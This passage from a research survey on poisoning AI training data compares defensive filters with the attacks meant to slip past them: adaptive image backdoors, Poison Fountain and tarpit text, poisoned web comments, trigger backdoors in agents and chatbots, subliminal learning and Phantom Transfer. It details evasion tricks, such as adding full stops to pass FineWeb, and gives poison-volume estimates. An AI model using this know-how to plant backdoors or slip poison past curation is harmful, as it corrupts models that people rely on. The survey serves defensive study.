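| Spectral Signatures | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 1.9% | 96.2% |

Spectral Signatures missed 54 of 2,241 poisoned images in the ordinary case and 1,050 in the adaptive one. But this attacker controlled the training, which a data poisoner can't do. The filters examined the images through a network that the attacker had trained to hide the difference between poisoned and clean ones. A developer who trained a fresh network on the same images would probably see the usual difference. The result matters most to developers who filter their data with someone else's model.

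Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, achieved a similar effect by changing only the data. They gave some of the images with the trigger their correct labels, so the network could not rely on the trigger alone and had to use the rest of the picture. They also made the trigger weaker and more varied in the training images than in the final attack. They compared two attacks built this way, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, with six older ones. Each attack used 150 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, and the adaptive attacks also used additional, correctly labelled images with the trigger.

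| Filter | Poison removed, six older attacks | Poison removed, Adaptive-Blend | Poison removed, Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE was the best of the four filters against older attacks, but after it filtered the data, Adaptive-Blend still worked 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%. Some older attacks also escaped Activation Clustering and SCAn entirely, although nobody had designed them to.

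Hiding the poison made Adaptive-Blend less effective. Without any filter, it worked 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the older attack it was based on. Adding more correctly labelled images hid the poison better but lowered the success rate further, to 56.5% in the most extreme case. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the researchers used around 1,000 mislabelled images. Qi and colleagues could still find some separation between poisoned and clean images, but they located the best dividing boundary by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a filter may not have.

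### Recent detectors

In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) assumed that networks become confident about poisoned items sooner than about many genuine ones, instead of relying on separation. Their method records how uncertain the network is about each item over many rounds of training, keeps the most uncertain items and trains a new model on those. On CIFAR-10 it kept 54% to 58% of the images without lowering accuracy. The Adaptive-Blend attack then succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% and 96.0% under two other recent defences.

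That comparison used poison equal to 5% of the images, or about 2,500, far more than Qi and colleagues used in their main tests. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested four adaptive attacks, with poison designed to keep the network uncertain or to be hard to learn. These attacks target the right assumption, although designers' own adaptive tests have a poor record. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that their method has no theoretical foundation. It also needs dozens of passes over the data, whereas developers of large language models typically use most of their text only once or a few times.

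Another approach is to train a detector on known poison. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) used an existing model to extract features from images, then trained simple classifiers to recognise images altered by three kinds of attack. They propose adding detectors as new attacks appear. Under this plan, a developer needs examples of an attack before building a detector for it, so an adaptive poisoner has good reason to try something new.

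### Strength and detectability

If a stronger backdoor is always easier to detect, a filter can still limit the harm by forcing attackers to use weak ones. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that more poison makes a backdoor work more reliably and survive later attempts to repair the model, but also makes it easier to find.

The detection score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With BadNets, a simple attack that adds a small patch to images, five poisoned images in CIFAR-10 produced a backdoor that worked 69% of the time, with a detection score of 0.56. Twenty images raised the success rate to 99% and the detection score to 0.80. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, 4,000 poisoned images gave a success rate of 93% and a detection score of 0.96.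 Removing a backdoor made with 10 images lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while removing one made with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two.

These scores, however, are for a detector that looks for poisoning in a finished model, using some trusted images, and never sees the training data. Its results can differ greatly from those of a data filter. In Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed none of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but Lukas and Kerschbaum detected models poisoned with Adaptive-Patch (0.73) about as well as those poisoned with BadNets (0.76). Adaptive-Patch also counts against a strict trade-off for data filters, since it evaded SPECTRE completely and still worked 97.5% of the time without a filter.

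Lukas and Kerschbaum mainly varied the number of poisoned images, and the trade-off looks weaker across different kinds of attack. On ImageNet, one attack worked 56% of the time and had a detection score of 0.95. Another, with a trigger optimised to mislead networks, worked 46% of the time and scored only 0.55. The attacks also used different numbers of images, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a better trigger can make an attack stronger without making it much easier to detect. An attacker who controlled the model's parameters did better still, with a backdoor that was hard to repair and to detect. No data poisoning attack they tested managed both, but a new trigger or a different detector could change that result.

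### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can recognise backdoors in general without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. A trigger, like a natural feature, is a pattern that occurs in some training items and helps the model predict their label. Suppose a data set contains many photographs of cats in hats, either because people like dressing up their cats or because a poisoner added the hats. If the pictures are identical in both cases, a filter that uses only the pictures will give the same result in both and be wrong in one.

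The researchers tried this by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing any labels. The trained model tended to classify other pictures as cats when they contained a hat. They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted in a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data, where adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph could make the model classify it as "tennis ball".

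The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, as the researchers acknowledge, so a good detector of edited images might have caught them. The experiment illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. The argument holds only if the poison could have occurred naturally, which isn't true of many practical attacks. A developer may also reasonably worry less about the tennis ball than about a secret planted trigger, even if both work in the same way, because the changed picture does contain a tennis ball and anyone can discover the effect.

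According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every existing defence makes some assumption that an attacker can violate. Some defences assume that the model represents poisoned and clean data separately, and Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data that broke this assumption. Others assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may not be. Still others assume that poisoned items don't help the model classify clean ones, but a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat may help it classify clean pictures of cats.

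Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's average output on items with that feature changes when one more such item is added to the training set. If *g*(*k*) is the average output after training with *k* of these items, the strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. This doesn't help a developer if the poisoner is satisfied with a weaker trigger.

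To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attack set-ups. The assumption held in seven of them. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and a random half still contained so much poison that one more item made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% solved the problem. An attacker who knew the sample size might exploit this weakness, although the developer could respond by trying several sizes.

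Removing the highest-scoring 10% of items, or 20% in the heavily poisoned case, raised accuracy on images with the trigger to 83–85% in all eight set-ups, from as low as 11% before filtering. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Training 100,000 models is feasible for small images but not for large language models.

The indistinguishability argument applies to filters that examine only the contents of the data. Provenance, the record of where items came from, who supplied them and when, can distinguish two otherwise identical data sets. If all the cats in hats came from one new account in the same week, the developer has a reason to suspect poisoning, which the pictures alone don't provide.

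## What language-model data filters test

Nobody designed quality filters to stop poison, but in 2026 two teams measured how much of it the filters stop. Zhang and colleagues ran four public pipelines on the output of tools that website owners already use against AI crawlers. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in a training set.

### Text and code made to mislead

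Poison Fountain is a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers through participating websites. When a crawler visits one of these sites, the site forwards the request to the service and passes the response back to the crawler. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the people behind the service want to damage machine intelligence because they consider it a threat to humanity.

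Crawler tarpits mainly waste a crawler's time. They answer each request with a generated page full of links to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link may never finish. One tarpit, Nepenthes, writes its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few words before it. The result reads normally for a phrase or two but makes no sense as a whole. Pages from another, Iocaine, contain little more than titles, strings of words and links.

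In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. They also generated thousands of tarpit pages on their own computers. They ran the text through rebuilt versions of three pipelines: FineWeb, DCLM (the pipeline from *DataComp-LM*) and C4, an older pipeline whose rules many later ones reuse. They ran the code through the pipeline for StarCoder2, a model that writes software. For comparison, they ran ordinary web pages and source code through the same filters.

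Three of the researchers then checked 322 of the Poison Fountain documents by hand. They looked for software functions that don't exist, real functions used wrongly, false factual claims and broken logic. By majority vote, they found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program saved an empty value whenever there was a real one to save. A news item described a baseball game with a team that doesn't exist.

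### Faulty code

The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of raw GitHub files. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. A program that does the wrong thing can pass all these checks. Of the audited code documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

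Somewhat stricter checks would not have helped much. Nearly all the Poison Fountain code (99.7%) followed the grammar of its programming language. A developer could also test whether the libraries a file refers to exist, but only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's references failed this test, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a large collection of genuine code. A filter that used this test would therefore remove a larger share of good code than of poison.

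These figures apply only if the code reaches the pipeline. StarCoder2 takes its data from software repositories, but Poison Fountain sends its output to web crawlers, so somebody would first have to upload the code to a repository. At least one tool already does this automatically, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much poisoned code is in public repositories.

### Faulty text

The results for text varied far more between pipelines.

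| Kind of text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages from the published FineWeb data set | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM let through about one of the 968 Poison Fountain texts, but it also discarded 99.8% of the raw web pages and nearly 99% of the pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters. Its effect on the finished training set depends on the ratio between the survival rates of poison and genuine text. About 0.1% of the poison survived, against 0.2% of the raw web pages, so DCLM would halve the proportion of poison at best, and both rates come from a handful of surviving documents.

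Comparison with the raw pages also makes FineWeb and C4 look worse at removing poison than they are. Both kept a larger share of Poison Fountain than of the raw pages, but only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, and these pipelines discard pages in other languages. Of the raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb therefore removed a larger share of the poison than of ordinary English pages, while C4 removed about the same share of each.

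A single FineWeb rule accounted for 97.2% of its removals of Poison Fountain text. The rule requires most of the words on a page to contain at least one letter. Technical documentation, which most Poison Fountain text imitates, often fails because it is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb removed genuine documentation of the same length even more often, so its success had little to do with the errors in the Poison Fountain text. C4, which lacks this rule, kept about half of the text of each kind.

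This protection would be easy to lose. In a sample of 50 Poison Fountain texts, 41 were written like documentation, and FineWeb kept only 1.6% of texts in that style. It kept 13.0% of all the texts, so it must have kept roughly (13.0 − 0.82 × 1.6) / 0.18, or 65%, of the others, such as fake news stories. The sample is small, so the true figure could be well above or below 65%. Still, a poisoner who dropped the documentation style would probably get several times as much text past FineWeb without making the errors any subtler.

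The filters did not make the remaining text more accurate, either. FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 text documents the researchers had audited, and 23 of those 27 were defective. The defective share was larger than before filtering, but with so few documents the increase may be due to chance.

### A full stop at the end of each paragraph

A tarpit that a blogger had built for a personal website got past the filters much more often than Nepenthes. Its pages survived FineWeb 69.1% of the time and C4 63.6% of the time. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied its page layout, filled it with Markov-chain nonsense based on Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and then changed one feature of the layout at a time.

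| Version of the page | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied layout | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words such as "the" removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Sixty links instead of five | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages of meaningless text when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but only 16.4% without the full stops. The likely cause is FineWeb's rule against pages on which few lines end with punctuation. The rule is published, so anyone can find it and satisfy it by adding one character per paragraph.

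Some other results are specific to this experiment. C4 rejected about half of the pages even in their best layout because it has a list of forbidden words and Darwin discusses sexual selection. With modern web text in place of Darwin, FineWeb kept 96.7%.

A layout that suits one pipeline can fail in another. Adding links didn't affect how many pages survived FineWeb, whose extraction tool discards lists of links as navigation, but fewer pages survived C4, which keeps those lists. Shorter paragraphs nearly eliminated the pages from FineWeb and let a few through DCLM. A poisoner can therefore optimise for one open pipeline, but reaching many requires satisfying rules that sometimes conflict.

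### What the quality classifiers prefer

Zhang and colleagues scored text directly with DCLM's learned quality classifier, skipping the earlier stages of the pipeline. The classifier put 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of genuine English web pages. It was trained to favour explanations and answers to instructions, and fake documentation closely resembles both. It also put 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the threshold, although those pages contain no articles. In the full pipeline, earlier rules removed Iocaine's pages before they reached the classifier.

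The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average educational-value score of 1.21 and genuine FineWeb pages an average of 1.14. Both averages are far below its threshold of 3, so it would discard most of the text from either source.

Researchers have also proposed filtering by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb pages, so it was more predictable than genuine writing. When the Nepenthes pages still contained their layout code, 68.1% of those based on books and 23.4% of those based on web text passed a perplexity filter. Without the code, which is so predictable that it had lowered the perplexity of the whole page, only about 1% of either kind passed.

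Poison Fountain might be an unusual case, and nobody has shown that its output harms a model. So Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poison from published attacks that did change how models behave. They compared each poisoned document with its clean original. In every pipeline, the poisoned and clean versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other, and in some cases the poisoned versions survived more often. One attack replaced a model's brief refusals with full, fluent answers, which quality rules tend to favour.

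### How much of it reaches a training set

Crawlers first have to find and save the poison. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 for eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of generated content. Three of the addresses had entries containing such content, for a total of 564 different documents.

| Source | Times saved | Different documents |
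|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's tarpit | 179 | 55 |

The blogger's tarpit showed the same few pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates would eliminate most of the copies. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so duplicate removal doesn't work against it and its output is hard to trace. The researchers looked for strings they could use to identify its output elsewhere, but each confirmed error appeared only once in their 2,000 documents. The strings that recurred came from genuine material that the service reuses.

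One page of Nepenthes nonsense also appeared in the published FineWeb data set, among 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had saved 36 Nepenthes pages. About 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages passed through the rebuilt FineWeb pipeline, a rate that predicts about one page from 36. This agreement is some evidence that the rebuilt pipeline behaves like the real one.

Fourteen documents are very few for Poison Fountain's purpose. Its creators want to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the share of poison in the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity from poisoning was roughly *C*ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the share of poison, and *C* and *a* are positive numbers that depend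 on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a corpus of billions of documents, fourteen make both ε and the damage almost zero. But the count for Poison Fountain covers only the developer's own address, and participating websites may have delivered more.

### Comments on other people's websites

A poisoner doesn't need to own a website or wait for crawlers to visit it. Many sites let strangers add text to existing pages, and Graf and colleagues asked how often such text would reach a training set. They call their method HalfLife. It multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

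chance of inclusion = (the page accepts comments) × (the comment survives text extraction) × (the page passes the filters)

To avoid harming anyone, the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own poison and processed the result as a developer would. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. The pages then went through the public filters for Olmo 3: 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Together that is 5.5%, so the whole chain gives

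0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The poison had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The filters accept or reject whole pages, and the average poisoned comment was under 40 words long.

Graf and colleagues also tested a poisoner who adapts. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, write a comment making a given false claim, then ran the page containing it through the pipeline. They told the model whether the page had passed and asked for a better version. Several rounds did not significantly raise the survival rate. One page passed with a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia. It scored 0.003 for quality, about 300 times the threshold for pages on that topic.

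The lack of improvement contrasts with the tarpit, where one character per paragraph raised survival from 16.4% to 91.9%. The difference is probably due to how much of the page the poisoner controls. A poisoner who writes the whole page can meet every rule about layout and style, whereas a commenter depends mostly on what the site's owner has written. A commenter could still choose which pages to target. Graf and colleagues point out that open pipelines give attackers plenty of information for this, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

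Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on pages saved by Common Crawl. A browser loads most advertisements after it has loaded the page, and Common Crawl saves only the original page. Even a crawler that waits for the advertisements mostly finds separate frames whose contents it can't read as text.

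### From 250 documents to 190,000 pages

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size they tested. If a comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, a poisoner has to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the poisoner would post only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 comments. An automated spammer could easily post that many.

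The estimate is optimistic for the poisoner because it treats every comment section as open. Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the poisoner could use only those pages, and they survived at the same rate as the others, the number of pages would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and human moderators would raise it further.

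More than one experiment supports the figure of 250, at least for simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same held when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the larger amount of clean text around it. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

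Combining the two studies still gives only a rough estimate, because the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, a poisoner would need 250 × 1,680 / 50 = 8,400 surviving comments, and would therefore have to target about six million pages. Nobody has tested which matters more for such short texts.

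The texts also differ in fluency. Each of the 250 documents contained hundreds of randomly chosen tokens, because the backdoor was meant to produce gibberish. The HalfLife comments were fluent questions and answers, and a filter that accepts them might well reject the gibberish.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison. They inserted poison into pages that had passed all the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

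| What the poison contained | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger string attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a passage's wording but keeps its meaning, so it badly weakens backdoors that depend on an exact string. About two thirds of the planted claims survived in this test. Paraphrasing also tidies up the claims it keeps, so a clumsy falsehood may look more reliable than it did on the original page. The triggers tested were artificial strings, and a rewriting model would be less likely to drop a trigger made of ordinary words or a particular subject.

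Rewriting thus pushes poisoners towards planting beliefs, which instruction tuning largely removed in experiments by Graf and colleagues. In their largest model, the effect that remained depended on the format of the comments. Chat transcripts still raised the preference for the poisoner's company by 2.6 percentage points, and questions and answers marked "Q" and "A" raised it by 2.2. Plain text with no labels, which would be the hardest for a filter to spot, had no remaining effect.

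### Poison that looks like poison

Quality filters stop some attacks completely. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the owner of a data set to find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response and keeps both out of the data. A computer then searches for other token sequences that push a model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret pair would, much as *Witches' Brew* did with images. When these sequences made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned the secret well enough for the owner to recognise it.

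The sequences look like a jumble of word fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a public quality classifier from the chip company Nvidia on the poisoned data, and it rated every sequence as low quality. They had not tried to disguise the poison, and they expect that further work could make it stealthier. An attacker would then have to search only among sequences that read well. This is the problem the attacker faces in Koh and colleagues' work, with a quality classifier as the constraint. Far fewer sequences would qualify, and the best of them might no longer teach the model the secret.

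Other researchers have since created backdoors using documents that look ordinary from the start. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a language model to write the poison, then trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor survived all the later training, which used only clean data. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the poisoned documents resembled normal software-development records and made up 0.1% of the training text.

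According to 凤凰网, the largest agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If every attempt had the same chance, about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. An 8% chance of running an attacker's command is still serious for an agent that people use every day. Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, but in Graf and colleagues' study of planted preferences, instruction tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. A developer can't assume from that result that later training will also remove a backdoor.

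### Are poisoners adapting?

Poison Fountain is the best chance to see poisoners respond to filters outside the laboratory. Between February and June 2026, its developer announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each version took effect on all participating websites without their owners having to do anything, so the developer could respond to a new filter within days.

There is no evidence that any of these versions was a response to a particular filter. The output suggests that the developer has not tuned it, at least against FineWeb. Most of the text imitates documentation, which FineWeb almost always removes, and the developer could have found this out by testing the output with FineWeb's public code.

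Users of poisoning tools and tarpits disagree about whether filters are a problem. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit threads containing testable claims about the tools' output. In 11 threads, people said the output passes training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. Both groups are partly right, since code in the output passes easily, but whether the text passes depends on the pipeline.

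A more recent case shows people adapting to AI systems in a looser sense. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group spread a false story that the US president had died of rabies, and that the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a time in its AI summaries. AdNews attributes such groups' success to posts that read like personal accounts by ordinary people, which AI companies value highly. But search summaries usually draw on pages the search engine has just found, so these posts probably never had to pass a training-data filter.

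Zhang and colleagues collected Poison Fountain's output in August 2026, after the 11 announcements, so their survival rates cannot show whether later versions survived filtering more often than earlier ones. Anyone with saved output from each version could get better evidence by running one unchanged filter over all of it and checking whether the survival rate rose.

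## When no single document looks wrong

A careful reader could find the errors in Poison Fountain's text and code, even though most filters missed them. In other poison, each document is accurate and harmless on its own, and the effect on the model comes from slight regularities across thousands of documents. A filter that checks one document at a time therefore has very little evidence of poisoning.

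### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, hidden instructions to adore an animal such as the wolf, then had it continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, which left 10,000 lists. They then fine-tuned (trained further) another copy of the same model, the student, on those lists, without ever showing it the instructions, and asked it about its favourite animal.

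Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when the researchers kept the model's default instructions throughout. A word filter can't prevent this, because the lists contain no words.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, depends on the common starting point. Suppose the teacher got its preference from a small change Δ to its parameters. On any set of prompts, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts as the original model, and training moves it in whatever direction reduces that difference. If training minimises squared error, the first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this step by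 Δ gives its overlap with the teacher's own change:

Δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

Because a square is never negative, the student moves towards the teacher whatever the prompts are about, unless the two models' outputs are identical. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Instructing a teacher leaves its parameters unchanged but has a similar effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instructions work much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal values. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while it wrote its lists, those lists had almost no effect on the student. Some animals had no usable vector in a given model, and preferences for them did not transfer, so a poisoner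 can't pick just any trait.

### Must teacher and student share a base model?

In the original experiments, the preference passed between copies of one base model. The open model Qwen learned almost nothing from data that GPT-4o had written. Tang and colleagues examined this condition more closely in small models, where they could vary the starting parameters and the order of the training data separately. They counted how many students named the animal more readily than every comparison student trained on clean numbers.

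| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of the effect, though not all, disappears without a shared base model. A company that keeps its base model private is therefore better protected than one that fine-tunes a public model, which a poisoner can download and use as the teacher.

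The effect is also fragile. In Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the default instructions before asking their questions. The preference vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, a common shortcut known as LoRA. Tang and colleagues later produced subliminal learning in a small Pythia model while training all the parameters, so Nief and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is a by-product of LoRA.

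### Where the signal is

Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the preference depends on the order of the numbers. They counted how often the teacher began a list with each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in those proportions. In Pythia models, the new lists transferred 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals. In OLMo models, they transferred only 5% to 36% as much, so most of the signal there came from something other than these frequencies.

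Suppose the number 512 makes up 1% of the numbers in clean lists and 1.2% in poisoned ones. A list of ten numbers contains it about 10% of the time if clean and 11% if poisoned, so its presence in any one list is almost no evidence of poisoning. Ten thousand lists contain it about 1,000 times if clean and 1,200 times if poisoned, and chance alone rarely moves such a count by more than about 60. A developer who had clean lists for comparison could tell that the whole set was odd, but not which lists to delete. Deleting lists until the frequency of 512 looked normal would help only if the developer did the same for every other statistic that carried the preference.

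### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text. In their threat model, an AI company fine-tunes a model on requests and answers that an attacker prepared. The data openly teaches the model to answer briefly, as the company wants, but also makes it favour something the attacker chose. The company may filter the data before training and audit the model afterwards.

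The attacker instructs a teacher model to favour the target when writing the answers, then removes any answer recognisably connected to the target. The remaining answers look like ordinary short replies. In the set that promotes Catholicism, for instance, the answer to a request for the capital of Spain is "Madrid."

The researchers used four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and trained four student models. They asked each student, in 50 wordings, for its favourite religion, president, leader or country. When Google's Gemma-3 had written the poison, students named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers from the same teacher.

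They tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that removed items at random, and tried six of them on every combination of target and student.

| Defence | Average share of answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% of items | 56% |
| Removal of items with unusually frequent words, compared with ordinary data | 52% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the same data | 53% |
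| Language model searching for signs of poisoning | 53% |
| Language model told the target and the method | 48% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 36% |

Random removal shouldn't help an attacker, so its five-point rise roughly indicates how much results vary between training runs. Only paraphrasing weakened the attack by clearly more than that, and even then most of the effect remained.

The researchers tried the other five defences only on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of these, including Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, look for outliers or clusters among numerical representations of the items. The model still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers after each was applied. The fifth was a classifier trained on real samples of the poison for all four targets, which no real defender would have. It cut the pro-Stalin attack's success rate from 65% to zero, but the other three attacks still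 succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

The filters worked on other attacks. The two basic ones, which were given no information about the attack, caught all the poison in a published backdoor data set whose items contained a conspicuous marker. Another test used a secret code in which the name of a flower stood for the answer to a multiple-choice question. A language model given the codebook found all 1,035 coded items and wrongly flagged none of 1,035 ordinary ones. No such codebook exists for Phantom Transfer, because even the people who made the poison don't know which features of the text carry the preference.

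### Across model families, and where the attack is weak

Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models far better than the number lists do. Poison written by Gemma-3 made GPT-4.1 name Reagan in 84% of answers. In later tests with smaller data sets, the rate was 96% in Alibaba's Qwen3, 74% in Meta's Llama 3.1 and only 6% in Gemma-4, a newer model from the same family as Gemma-3.

The attack is weaker with some data-writing models and some targets. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin data, no student named Stalin in more than 2% of answers, perhaps because GPT-4.1 did not readily take on the role. The attack also often failed with other targets. Draganov and colleagues made data sets for 30 public figures and trained Gemma-3 models of three sizes on them. Mentions rose by at least ten percentage points for 11 of the 30 figures in the largest model and for six in the two smaller models. The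 attack tended to work better for people the model already favored, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela.

The effect also depends on how open the requests are. Five thousand poisoned answers to very open requests, such as asking for a description or a metaphor, made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time. With the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open requests, the rate stayed below 20%.

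Success also depended on the share of poison in the data. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean items worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered and the share hardly did. A plausible reason is that clean answers train the same everyday behaviour that Phantom Transfer tries to shift, so they counteract the poison, whereas clean text seldom contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to weaken the backdoor.

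Draganov and colleagues suspect that all language models learn similar associations between a subject and certain wording or framing. A teacher model told to favour Britain might then choose slightly different words and examples throughout, and another model would connect them with Britain. This guess would explain why the attack works across model families and after paraphrasing, and why it works best when the teacher's answers are less constrained. The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect by adding a steering vector to the teacher. The resulting text openly praised the target, but in most cases students trained on it named the target, or something closely related, less than 20% of the time.

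### What "cannot be filtered" means

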